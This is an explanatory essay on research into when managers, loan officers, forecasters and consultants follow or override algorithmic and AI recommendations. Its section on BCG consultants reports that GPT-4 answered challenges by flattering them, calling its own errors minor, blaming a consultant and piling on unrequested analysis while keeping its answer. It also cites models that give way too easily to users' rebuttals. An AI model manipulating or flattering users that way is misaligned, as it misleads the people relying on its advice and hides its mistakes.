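Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did better with the 75 per cent AI than with the 85 per cent one. But the difference in correct decisions was only one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. The evidence is a little stronger on a ten-point score that also took account of recruiters' confidence, where the difference was about 0.2 points and on the border of statistical significance.

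Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé with the 75 per cent AI than with the 85 per cent one, which supports part of the model. However, the model also predicts that people work hardest without AI, and recruiters without AI took about as long as those with the 85 per cent AI. The worse AI seems to have made recruiters take extra care, perhaps because they had to work out what to do with doubtful advice. The better AI does not seem to have reduced their effort.

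Extra care was also much less useful than it is in the model. There, recruiters who study an application always reach the right answer, which Dell'Acqua acknowledges is a simplification. Recruiters working alone were actually right only 72 per cent of the time, less often than any of the AIs. If recruiters had accepted every recommendation from the 85 per cent AI, they would have been right about 85 per cent of the time, roughly ten percentage points more than they were. For this task, an employer would have done better to use that AI without a recruiter than to buy a less accurate one to keep recruiters attentive.

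The agreement rates imply that recruiters corrected about half of the 85 per cent accurate AI's errors but wrongly overrode about 22 per cent of its right answers, which explains the ten-point drop in accuracy. By the break-even rule, wrongly overriding just 9 per cent or so would have cancelled the gain from those corrections.

Recruiters agreed with the 75 per cent AI only 53 per cent of the time, which is surprisingly low. Recruiters who never looked at its advice would have agreed with it about 63 per cent of the time if they were equally accurate and their errors were independent of the AI's. One possible reason for the low agreement is that this AI erred mostly on applicants whom recruiters found easy to judge. Dell'Acqua built the two AIs from different algorithms, so they probably differed in which mistakes they made as well as in how many. Recruiters may have done relatively well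 with the worse AI because its mistakes were easier to spot.

Experienced recruiters were less inclined than the others to follow the AI's advice, whether it was good or bad, as were the senior radiologists and cardiologists in the medical experiments. The AI that was 75 per cent accurate improved experienced recruiters' accuracy by 3.1 points and the others' by 0.4. The near-perfect AI improved experienced recruiters' accuracy by 10.9 points and the others' by 16.8.

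### Reasons that contradict the recommendation

The recruiters knew how often their AI was wrong but had no information about which recommendations to doubt. *The Power of Disagreement*, by Tian Lu and colleagues, reports a field experiment in which loan evaluators received an algorithm's recommendations and could override them. Only some evaluators also saw the main factors behind each recommendation, which they could check for signs that it was wrong.

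In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said that seeing these reasons made evaluators' overrides more selective and more effective, though not much more frequent. The improvement came from fairly few cases, in which the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict one another or did not fit the applicant. For example, an algorithm might recommend refusing a loan while listing a steady income and a good repayment record as main factors. Evaluators were more likely to override such recommendations, and those overrides were more likely to improve the decision.

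A firm that looked only at the number of overrides would have missed the improvement. Suppose, with invented figures, that an algorithm is right about 900 of 1,000 loans. Evaluators who cannot see its reasons override 60 recommendations, correcting 25 errors and introducing 35, so accuracy falls from 90 to 89 per cent. Evaluators who can see the reasons override 65, only five more, but they correct 45 errors and introduce 20, so accuracy rises to 92.5 per cent.

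The evaluators' corrections mainly helped creditworthy people whom the lender would otherwise have refused. The number of loans to people who later defaulted did not rise significantly. Lu considers this fairer, because a wrongful refusal harms the applicant.

Lu describes the experiment as changing what loan officers could see, whereas ASU News introduces it as encouraging them to question AI. The algorithm was already highly accurate, and too much disagreement with it made decisions worse, so simply telling staff to challenge it more often would probably have increased errors.

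Written explanations misled lay people in the skin-image study, but those explanations justified every prediction, right or wrong, so they were unlikely to contradict it. The loan algorithm's reasons, by contrast, could conflict with its recommendation, and the evaluators knew enough about lending to notice. A lender that showed only a coarse risk score, as in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, would hide such conflicts.

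### A banker between the AI and the customer

Unlike a loan evaluator, who makes the final decision, a banker who advises investors makes a recommendation that the customer can ignore. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied both the banker's recommendation and the customer's decision in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans.

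Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten loans, with €10 at stake for a correct recommendation. They gave a risk rating and advised for or against investing, then saw an AI's risk rating and could change their answers. The AI had been right about 73 per cent of loans in earlier tests. It used the same seven facts about each loan that the bankers saw, including the amount, the interest rate and the borrower's income.

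The bankers' final recommendations were right 3 percentage points less often than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. The reported test implies a range of roughly 8 points worse to 2 points better, so the experiment does not rule out a modest loss of quality.

The bankers disagreed with the AI in 30 per cent of their final recommendations. Because the only choices were to invest or not, being 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI overall means that they were right in about 45 per cent of these disagreements. They needed to be right in half to match the AI. This is a respectable result for people who had no information that the AI lacked, but it gives the bank little reason to expect that adding a banker would improve the advice.

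The banker made a much bigger difference to the customers. Yang and colleagues recruited 137 customers at two branches and analysed the decisions of 130. Each customer had €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans, and decided once before and once after receiving advice. The researchers randomly assigned customers to receive advice from the AI or from a banker who had worked with it. A third group received the banker's advice without being told that AI had been involved.

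For each loan, the banker's advice was the most common answer among the bankers who had assessed it. It differed from the AI's recommendation on two of the ten loans, but both sources were right on seven. Customers' final decisions nevertheless matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker working with AI. On loans where both sources gave the same advice, 79 per cent of decisions matched it when it came from the banker and 68 per cent when it came from the AI.

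The effect was 21 points for risky loans and 9 points for safer ones, though the smaller effect could be due to chance. Customers who thought the advice came from a banker alone followed it about as much as those who knew about the AI, so the idea that a person and a machine would correct each other's mistakes does not seem to have attracted customers. Yang and colleagues conclude from a further online experiment with 100 people that the banker's involvement mainly increased customers' emotional trust in the advice.

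Yang and colleagues estimate that final payoffs were 45 per cent higher with the banker's involvement. The estimate uses the logarithm of each payoff, which gives great weight to decisions in which a customer lost nearly everything, so avoiding a few of those losses can produce a large percentage increase. The figure therefore does not necessarily mean that the average customer ended up with 45 per cent more money.

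Customers gained because the advice was usually right. If it had been poor, a banker's name on it would probably have cost them money. Yang and colleagues warn against assuming the same benefit where the AI is unreliable. Human review can therefore make people more willing to follow a model's advice without improving that advice.

### When discretion helped

People were most likely to improve on a model when they had information it lacked. Merchants could have such information about a new car part, whereas the bankers had only the seven facts given to the AI. But private information did not guarantee good overrides. The same specialist managers at Zalando proposed both profitable and wasteful discounts.

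Zalando's ranking offers a way to keep the profitable discounts and block the others. However, it relies on margins predicted from the company's forecasts, so if a manager knows about a trend that the forecasts have missed, the ranking may place a good discount near the bottom. The company would then block the kind of override it employs specialists to make. The ranking worked well enough on average, but a firm that used it would still need a way for managers to appeal blocked discounts.

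A firm can collect what people know before the model makes its recommendation. Kawaguchi tested this in a field experiment with a drinks vending-machine business (*When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*). Workers were generally reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which products to stock, but became more willing when it incorporated their own forecasts, which let them use what they knew without overriding it.

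The experiments provide less evidence about incentives. Dell'Acqua rewarded accuracy, as did Yang and colleagues, but neither study compared different rewards. Outside an experiment, an employee's interests may differ from the goal of the software. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, an earlier study of a supermarket chain, points out that store managers may reject automated orders for this reason. A manager who is blamed for empty shelves but does not pay for excess stock has good reason to inflate orders, even if the forecasts improve.

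Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI also spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85 per cent AI. Over 1,000 résumés, that adds more than three hours of work for perhaps ten more correct decisions, if the one-point difference in accuracy is real. The extra time would be more useful if recruiters could spend it on the résumés the AI was most likely to have misjudged.

Loan evaluators could do something like this because the algorithm's reasons showed them where to look. The convenience-store managers fell into a compliance trap, which suggests that they could not tell when their system was weak. A screen showing how far recent forecasts had missed actual sales of each item might have helped them leave the reliable recommendations alone and change the others.

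## Company records of overridden recommendations

Few firms block their managers' decisions at random, as Zalando did. Most have only records of which recommendations their staff overrode and what happened next, and these usually show the result of the chosen option alone. A shop that cuts the price of a coat does not learn how many it would have sold at the higher price, and a bank that refuses a loan does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid it.

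Sales forecasts are a partial exception. A company that keeps both the software's forecast and the planner's revised one can compare each with actual sales.

### Planners who change forecasts

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. On average, planners changed 75 per cent of the statistical forecasts. The drug company held 17 forecast review meetings a month, taking about 80 hours of managers' time. Only the retailer's planners left most forecasts unchanged, probably because four of them had more than 26,000 to handle each week.

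At the three companies other than the retailer, planners' changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Large changes tended to help, while small ones had little effect and sometimes made the forecast worse. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make a large change only when they have a good reason, such as a promotion missing from the software's data, because senior managers will notice if the change turns out to be wrong. Planners seemed to make many of the small changes mainly to show that they were doing their job.

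Downward changes improved accuracy much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast from 600 to 650 and the company sells 580. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, some of it picked up from colleagues in sales and marketing. If the planners had made only their downward changes, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

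That contrast is probably exaggerated, because the researchers measured errors as a percentage of actual sales. A forecast of twice the actual sales is wrong by 100 per cent, but a forecast of half the actual sales is wrong by only 50 per cent, so the measure favours low forecasts. Low forecasts can also look accurate because they limit sales. Neither problem explains why so many upward changes went the wrong way. Fildes and Goodwin do not recommend banning upward changes, and a company that did so would run short of stock whenever a planner correctly expected a promotion to raise sales above the model's forecast.

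At the retailer, upward changes raised the average error from 32 to 65 per cent. But its planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than predicting sales, and they called the result a forecast. If the software predicts 500 units, the planner enters 550 to avoid running out, and the shop sells 500, the planner's figure counts as a 10 per cent error even though it served its purpose. Forecast accuracy was therefore the wrong test of these changes, though they may still have been wasteful, because the planners had never worked out how much extra stock was worth holding.

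Planners do not seem to have done better with newer software. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) covers 30 million AI forecasts of daily sales at a large European retailer. Large upward changes were again common and often inaccurate, while large downward ones were rarer and more accurate. According to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university where the study began, planners changed about 5 per cent of the forecasts and improved only half of those. On average their changes added nothing, as the break-even rule implies if the good and bad changes were equally large.

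One reason was that planners adjusted for the weather or a discount when the software had already accounted for it. When they had information the software did not have, such as news of a local event, their chance of improving the forecast could rise above 70 per cent.

In the British researchers' most recent follow-up, *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to reduce accuracy, and large downward ones were especially likely to improve it. But there was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked, and they often seemed to react to irrelevant cues. This casts some doubt on the earlier suggestion that large changes work because planners have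 good reasons for them.

Fildes and colleagues also found that correcting for planners' usual bias improved forecasts. The simplest correction would take 10 per cent off the forecasts of a planner who is normally 10 per cent too high. A company could then keep some of what its planners know without arguing with them about each change.

Planners may also judge software more harshly when they think of it as AI. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Managers reacted more strongly to errors by the AI. The retailer changed the model and its label at the same time, so its records alone could not separate the effects of the two. The researchers report that managers treated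 AI and traditional forecasts differently even when the two performed identically. This resembles algorithm aversion, but the managers were not rejecting the AI on principle, since they made smaller changes as the forecasts improved.

### Price cuts at Zara

The fashion retailer Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. One manager per country decides, usually every week, which prices to cut. In 2008 Zara tested software that forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue. Gallien and Caro (2012), in *Clearance pricing optimization for a fast-fashion retailer*, report that the software increased clearance revenue by about 6 per cent in a controlled experiment in all Belgian and Irish stores. Zara then gradually introduced the software in other countries, but left the final decision to the managers.

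In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) compared the recommended prices with the prices managers chose. The table shows the results for the winter 2010 sale.

| Manager's price | Zara's own stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Lower | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Higher | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Franchise managers overrode the software more than half the time, usually to charge less. Across all countries, the median recommended cut from the previous week's price was zero, while the median cut managers made was 19.9 per cent.

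The managers were probably still following an old rule. Before the software arrived, their weekly reports showed how long the stock would last at the current rate of sales, and they usually cut the price if the stock would outlast the clearance period. But a shop can earn more by leaving some stock unsold. If it sells 80 of 100 coats at £50, it takes £4,000, and if it cuts the price to £35 and sells them all, it takes only £3,500. Zara paid managers in proportion to revenue, so they had no financial reason to sell everything if that meant taking less money. However, the new software still prominently displayed the same kind of stock figures as the old reports.

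The pattern of overrides fits this explanation. The probability of an override rose by about one percentage point for each additional week that stock would last. Managers of Zara's own stores also overrode more often when they had more prices to set, and tended to merge price groups, which left them with fewer decisions. Franchise managers with more prices to set were slightly more likely to accept the software's prices.

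It is harder to tell how much revenue the overrides cost. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that the more often managers departed from the advice, the less revenue they earned. But managers were more likely to override when stock was selling slowly, and unpopular clothes bring in less money anyway. A manager with a lot of unpopular stock could therefore override more and earn less even if every override was right. The experiment in Belgium and Ireland is better evidence that the new process was good on average, but it does not show which overrides were mistakes. Some of the managers' discounts at Zalando, after all, made a good deal of money.

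The agreement rates are also hard to interpret. Prices could not rise during the sale, so a median recommended cut of zero means that at least half of the recommendations were to leave the price alone. A manager who never looked at the software and never changed a price would have been counted as following it at least half the time.

Zara tried to increase agreement by changing what managers saw. In 2011 it added a revenue score to the screen, which compared clearance revenue with the value of the initial stock at regular prices. This had no significant effect. In 2012 it added the manager's own score from the same week of the previous year, and agreement among franchise managers rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores. Managers may have found the score hard to interpret without an earlier one to compare it with.

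Agreement rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had followed the software least and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Some of this convergence may be chance, because people with an unusually high or low rate in one season tend to be closer to the average in the next. This would not explain the overall rise in agreement.

Zara changed everyone's screen at the same time, so the estimate depends on using its own stores as a comparison group. Their managers had helped design the changes and may have responded to them too, in which case the true effect on franchises was larger. Franchise managers may also have been catching up for other reasons. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recommend educating managers about such software as well, but did not test any training. After both changes to the screen, average agreement was still below 70 per cent.

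### A lender that brought back loan officers

A small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, began using an AI model to make its lending decisions in 2021, then hired new loan officers in 2023. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the company could no longer cover the risk of a doubtful loan by charging more. The model was rejecting so many applicants that the business could not grow. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when people made the final decisions again.

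Under the new system, a customer officer helps the applicant complete the application and collects information about the business. The AI model analyses this information together with credit records, consumption data and other sources, using more than 20,000 variables in all. It produces a report that recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then meets online with the applicant and the customer officer for about 30 minutes, decides whether to lend and on what terms, and files a report.

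Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing 61 per cent of them. Officers were more generous than the model, as the averages in the table show.

| Average terms | Model | Loan officers |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |

The officers' decisions reduced estimated profit by an average of about 0.5 per cent of the amount lent. The median effect was close to zero, and officers added value in 52 per cent of cases, but a minority of very bad results pulled down the average. Even after the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases, the worst result was a loss of 27 per cent of the amount lent and the best was a gain of 11 per cent.

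Chen and colleagues estimated what borrowers would have done on the model's terms from what those borrowers did on the officers' terms. In one example, the model recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 per cent interest, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8 per cent. The borrower drew 100,000. The researchers assumed that with half the limit the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid it on the same dates and in the same proportions. They recalculated the interest at the model's rate. The loan earned 5,933 yuan on the officer's terms and would have earned an estimated 3,491 on the model's, so the officer added 2,442 yuan, or 2.4 per cent of the amount drawn.

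This method may overstate the model's performance because it assumes that borrowers would have accepted the model's higher interest rates and repaid just as reliably. It may also understate performance, because borrowers might have found a smaller loan easier to repay.

A bigger problem is that the method treats a recommended refusal as a loan at the model's suggested limit. Suppose the model recommends refusing a loan but suggests a limit of 100,000 yuan, the officer approves 200,000, and the company loses 60,000 when the borrower defaults. The method counts a loss of roughly 30,000 under the model's recommendation, although following it would have cost the company nothing. If the borrower repays, the method credits the model with profit on the loan, even though the model recommended refusal.

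The average of −0.5 per cent therefore mostly measures the officers' changes to the terms. It does not show whether the company gained by making loans the model would have refused. The average loan in the sample earned about 13,150 yuan before staff costs, so the company may well have gained if the loans the model opposed were also profitable on average. In a further test, the researchers replaced the model's interest rate on those loans with the average rate on the previous month's loans, since the company could have lent the money to someone else. Their findings about when officers helped were much the same, but this test still did not treat the loans as refused.

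The study covers only approved loans, because applicants who are turned away leave no repayments to measure. It omits every case in which the model recommended a loan and the officer refused it, so it cannot show whether those refusals avoided defaults or lost good customers. Officers could still have followed most of the model's recommendations to refuse, even though 61 per cent of the loans they approved went against its recommendation. In an invented example, the model recommends refusing 900 of 1,000 applicants, and officers approve 122 of those 900 and 78 of the other 100. The 122 make up 61 per cent of the approved loans, but officers followed 86 per cent of the recommendations to refuse.

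Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) dealt with a similar gap in bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Cases were assigned almost at random to stricter and more lenient judges, which let the researchers estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A lender could try the same approach if it assigned applicants to officers at random and some officers approved more applicants than others.

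### When the loan officers helped

The Chinese records are more informative about which officers' decisions turned out well. The table compares loans with and without a given feature, adjusting for the month, industry and officer. A positive figure means that the officer's decision added more profit, or cost less, relative to the model's terms.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in percentage points |
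|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 7.7% | +0.86 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.60 |
| Officer wrote long comments | 26.9% | +0.52 |
| Borrower had unpaid loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.39 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5.0% | −1.05 |
| Officer was behind colleagues on approvals | 55.1% | −0.70 |
| Officer had little recent experience of the industry | 21.6% | −0.68 |
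| Officer approved the loan late on a Friday | 2.9% | −0.63 |
| Officer approved the loan just before dinner | 8.0% | −0.37 |

Officers did better when they recorded soft information. For example, one applicant had a lawsuit pending but was the plaintiff, and another had a son willing to help pay the interest. A half-hour conversation can easily bring out such facts, which might be missing from a credit record.

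The same freedom let officers favour people from their own province, or approve weak applications to keep up with colleagues. The company encouraged this competition by displaying officers' progress on a large screen in real time. Officers also did worse on complicated applications, where they had to weigh up the borrower's other debts. The evidence on tiredness is weaker, because the two measures of it, busy hours and the half hour before dinner, were no longer statistically significant when the researchers considered all the factors together.

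These are correlations, and some may have other causes. For instance, officers might leave their most awkward applications until Friday afternoon. Each factor explains very little of the variation between loans, so the company could not use any one of them to predict reliably which decisions would go wrong.

The lender's records also offer some evidence on incentives, which the field experiments in firms did not vary. In July 2024 the company began to judge officers on how many loans they approved and how many of those loans defaulted, giving the two measures equal weight. Soft information was then associated with larger gains than before. Shared origins and late Friday approvals no longer had a significant effect, although officers who were behind their colleagues still did worse. Complex applications and tiredness became more of a problem, perhaps because officers were thinking harder about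 each loan. The policy applied to every officer from the same date, so other changes in the second half of 2024 may also have contributed.

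## Managers and consultants working with chat models

Zara's software gave managers a price, and the Chinese lender's model gave officers a report. A manager who uses a chat model can also ask for its reasons, raise an objection or tell it to check its work. Doing so helps catch mistakes only if the model tends to reply differently when its first answer was wrong than when it was right.

Suppose a chat model answers 70 of 100 business questions correctly, and a manager asks "Are you sure?" after every answer. The model withdraws 12 of its 30 wrong answers and 7 of its 70 right ones. A withdrawn answer is wrong 63 per cent of the time (12 of 19), so the manager has good reason to drop it. An answer the model keeps is right 78 per cent of the time (63 of 81). The manager would learn nothing by asking if the model withdrew right and wrong answers at the same rate, whether that rate was 30 per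 cent, zero or 100 per cent.

### Executives and Nvidia's share price

*Research*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), describes an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. Each saw a recent chart of Nvidia's share price, which had risen sharply, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly divided them into two groups. One group discussed the stock with colleagues, without AI, while the other consulted ChatGPT and spoke to nobody. Everyone then made a second forecast.

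In *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, Çelebi (2025) reports that executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion group's proved more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a forecast with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, while the discussion group became less likely to do so.

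The accuracy result depends heavily on how Nvidia's price happened to move. Suppose an executive first forecasts $140 and the price ends at $130. The average shift after using ChatGPT would increase the error from $10 to $15.11, while the average shift after a discussion would reduce it to $7.80. If the price ended at $150 instead, the error would be $4.89 after using ChatGPT and $12.20 after a discussion, and ChatGPT would look more helpful. Because the experiment covered only one stock over one month, it is much better evidence that ChatGPT made executives more optimistic than that it generally makes forecasts worse.

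Other evidence also suggests that the optimism was a mistake. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested language models' forecasts of stock returns from past returns and price charts. Stocks that have done well tend to fall back over short periods, but the models' forecasts gave too much weight to recent performance. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), an account of a talk by Green, the models made this mistake despite demonstrable knowledge of the bias, and better prompts reduced it only modestly. An executive who asks a model to check for the bias may therefore get an excellent explanation of it but a forecast that is hardly better. People also extrapolate from recent performance, so an executive and a model given the same chart may well err in the same direction.

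The number of decimal places in a forecast is a weak measure of the forecaster's confidence. If ChatGPT applies 4 per cent growth to a price of $138.25, it gets $143.78, and an executive who copies that figure may feel no more certain than before. It would have been better to ask executives for a price range and check how often the actual price fell inside it.

The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's detailed, confident replies impressed executives, and that colleagues restrained one another because nobody wanted to look naive. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately. It also had no group that reconsidered alone, and none that used ChatGPT and then talked to colleagues, which is what the researchers recommend. The ChatGPT version used had no live market data, so a chatbot that can look up current news might give different advice.

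### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Consultants working on a business case can check a model's analysis against the documents. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, staff used interview notes and financial data to recommend which of a fictional company's three clothing brands deserved investment. MIT Sloan reports that staff with GPT-4 performed 13 percentage points worse on correctness than those without it, and that those who also received an overview performed 24 points worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, one of the researchers, said people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

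Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers to the brand case. The researchers, Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues, logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

Accounts differ on whether the sample was 72 or 244 people. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, and the researchers' own article in Fortune (2026) both give 244 consultants, and the Fortune article also reports nearly 5,000 interactions. The 4,339 prompts would average about 60 per person for 72 people, or 18 for 244. The log may therefore cover the larger group, of whom 72 challenged the model.

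Randazzo and colleagues found that GPT-4's replies escalated as consultants pressed harder, a pattern the researchers call "persuasion bombing". At first, GPT-4 added statistics and other information that supported its recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised to be transparent, but still recommended the same brand. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the consultant.

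Some of these replies could have made mistakes harder to find. GPT-4 apologised for errors but described them as minor, and in one reply it attributed the confusion to the consultant not providing financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* also reports that it gave users large amounts of analysis they had not requested. Suppose a consultant points out one wrong growth rate and receives a new table with 20 more figures. Checking them at a minute each would take 20 minutes, and the consultant may accept the recommendation just to finish the job.

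Downes (2026) objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the case has a correct answer. Graders marked recommendations as correct or incorrect, but this shows only that the researchers had settled on an answer. If a sensible consultant could defend another brand, it is less worrying that GPT-4 did so too. Downes also argues that language models imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer, and a business student might defend a case analysis against a professor in much the same way.

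The transcripts also do not show whether the replies misled anyone, because a good answer to a mistaken objection would contain data and logic too. Reading only the long exchanges would make GPT-4 seem to defend its answers more often than it did. Suppose GPT-4 conceded half of all challenges, and consultants kept challenging it until it did. Of 100 conversations, only 25 would reach a third challenge, and in all 25 GPT-4 would already have defended its answer twice.

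Researchers could measure the effect of the rhetoric by randomly giving consultants either a plain or a persuasive reply to the same objection, then comparing how many kept a wrong recommendation. The 13-point drop is better evidence of harm, because it comes from a comparison of people with and without GPT-4. But many of the people with GPT-4 may have accepted its first answer without objecting.

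The accuracy of consultants' recommendations seems to have depended on how they used GPT-4. Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, reports that 27 per cent of the 244 consultants handed nearly the whole task to the model, while 60 per cent worked through it in continuous back-and-forth with it. The remaining 14 per cent asked narrow questions, such as the formula for compound annual growth, and gave the most accurate recommendations. Such answers were easy to check, and these consultants still had to choose the brand themselves. However, the consultants chose how to work, so the best analysts may have preferred narrow questions.

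No one seems to have repeated the consultant study with newer models. The nearest evidence points to the opposite problem, though it did not involve professionals at work. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested how often models, including GPT-4.1, sided with a user who disputed their answer. On average, they did so 56.1 per cent of the time when the user gave a full argument and 84.5 per cent of the time after one kind of casual rebuttal. GPT-4.1 sided with the user less often than average, at about 36 per cent for full arguments.

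A consultant gains little from a model that changes its answer so easily, because a mistaken objection may lead it to drop a correct one. Neither result necessarily holds for today's much stronger models. A company could check by raising valid and invalid objections to its own model's answers and comparing how often the model changes its answer in each case.

Randazzo and colleagues advise people to check facts outside the chat, and advise companies to have separate models criticise the answers. The trial that put a traffic light beside ChatGPT's advice gives some support to the second idea, although the models may make some of the same mistakes.

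### A person, a language model and a formula

In business, the source of advice besides the language model is often a conventional algorithm. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of combining such an algorithm with a person and a language model. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants managed stocks of clothing in a game, with demand taken from real sales at the retailer H&M. They earned money on each unit sold and paid to store any left over.

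The algorithm was a standard ordering formula that sets a target from past demand, subtracts the stock on hand and on order, and recommends ordering the difference, up to a cap. Each participant was assigned three products to manage, each under a different arrangement, in random order. Participants completed 187 of the 207 possible games. The score in the table is profit as a share of what a player would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over.

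| Who placed the orders | Advice available | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | None | 0.376 |
| Person | Formula | 0.466 |
| Language model | Formula | 0.482 |
| Language model | Formula, plus a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person | Formula and language model, with its reasons | 0.534 |

People who saw both kinds of advice scored about 11 per cent higher than the language model alone, and 15 per cent higher than people who saw only the formula. This is complementarity, but every player had the formula, so "person alone" here means a person with a conventional tool.

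When the language model placed the orders and people could only write guidance for it every four periods, the average score was no higher than when the model worked alone. This arrangement is the closest to supervising an AI agent. Baek and colleagues accept that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance could change the result.

People seem to have helped most when something went wrong that the formula could not detect. For one product, some orders never arrived. Suppose the formula's target is 100 units, and the shop has 40 on the shelf and 60 on order. If the 60 are lost, the formula still counts them and recommends ordering nothing. The language model sometimes accounted for lost orders and sometimes followed the formula, and participants corrected it by ordering more. They also ordered fewer blazers than the model recommended in summer and more as autumn approached.

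The formula was still useful because the language model adjusted its orders too little for costs. In 1,320 simulated games without people, Gemini 3 Flash working alone had stock left over in 74 per cent of periods when a missed sale cost as much as storing an unsold unit for one period. This rose only to 76 per cent when a missed sale cost 19 times as much, although the model should then have held far more stock. The formula's figure rose from 47 to 60 per cent. The language model could also respond to random variation as if demand had changed. When demand was stable, the formula scored 0.802 and the language model 0.653.

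A higher average does not prove that advice and judgement improved each other, because the average would also rise if weak players copied the language model and strong players ignored it. Nobody would then have beaten both their own unaided score and the model's. Baek and colleagues therefore estimated the minimum share of people who did beat both. Suppose 70 per cent of people would score no more than 0.5 if they took the better of their own score and the model's, but only 30 per cent score that low when they use its advice. At least 40 per cent must then have beaten both scores.

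The estimated minimums for the three products were 60, 30 and 36 per cent. These figures are less reliable than they look. Each comes from comparing groups of only about 20 people at the point where the gap between them is largest, so chance alone would usually produce a positive figure. The average gain over the better of the two was clearly positive for only one product, and slightly negative for the one with the 30 per cent estimate.

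The experiment also cannot show how much the language model's reasons helped, since everyone who saw its recommended order saw the reasons too. Participants could not question those reasons, so the result provides little evidence about the value of a conversation with the model.

### When staff consult a second AI

Employees can also ask their own chatbot about a company's recommendation. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) studied this in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, using a forecasting game that 69 people played as part of a university course assignment. Acting as city managers, they forecast figures such as the number of applications for a municipal grant, saw advice, and forecast again. The game presented the advice as coming from the city's AI, a personal AI or a human expert, but the researchers had set all the numbers in advance.

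When only one source was available, participants gave its advice a weight of 0.65 in their final forecasts if it was the city's AI, and 0.55 if it was the personal AI or the expert. But when Liu and Sinchaisri calculated the weight in each round and averaged it, the city's AI had the lowest weight, at 0.38, compared with 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. The final forecasts therefore do not show that participants trusted the city's AI most.

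The two methods differ because the first gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the participant's forecast. If a participant moves 80 units towards advice that is 100 units away, and ignores advice that is 10 units away, the weights for the two rounds are 0.8 and 0. Their simple average is 0.4, but the first method gives 0.79.

When participants saw both AIs, they gave a weight of 0.37 to the city's AI, 0.28 to the personal AI and 0.35 to their own first forecast. Their own forecast also had a weight of 0.35 when the city's AI was the only adviser. Adding the personal AI therefore seems to have reduced the weight participants gave to the city's AI and not the weight they gave to their own forecast, although the tasks differed and always came in the same order.

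Suppose a manager's first forecast is 400, the company's AI recommends 500 and a personal AI recommends 600. At these weights, the final forecast is 493. If the two AIs swap recommendations, the final forecast rises only to 502. In both cases, the company's log would record a partial override of its own AI but not the manager's deference to the personal AI.

Participants' average errors fell by 34 to 41 per cent after the advice stage, depending on the part of the game. The study had no group without advice, so some of the improvement may have come from participants thinking again.

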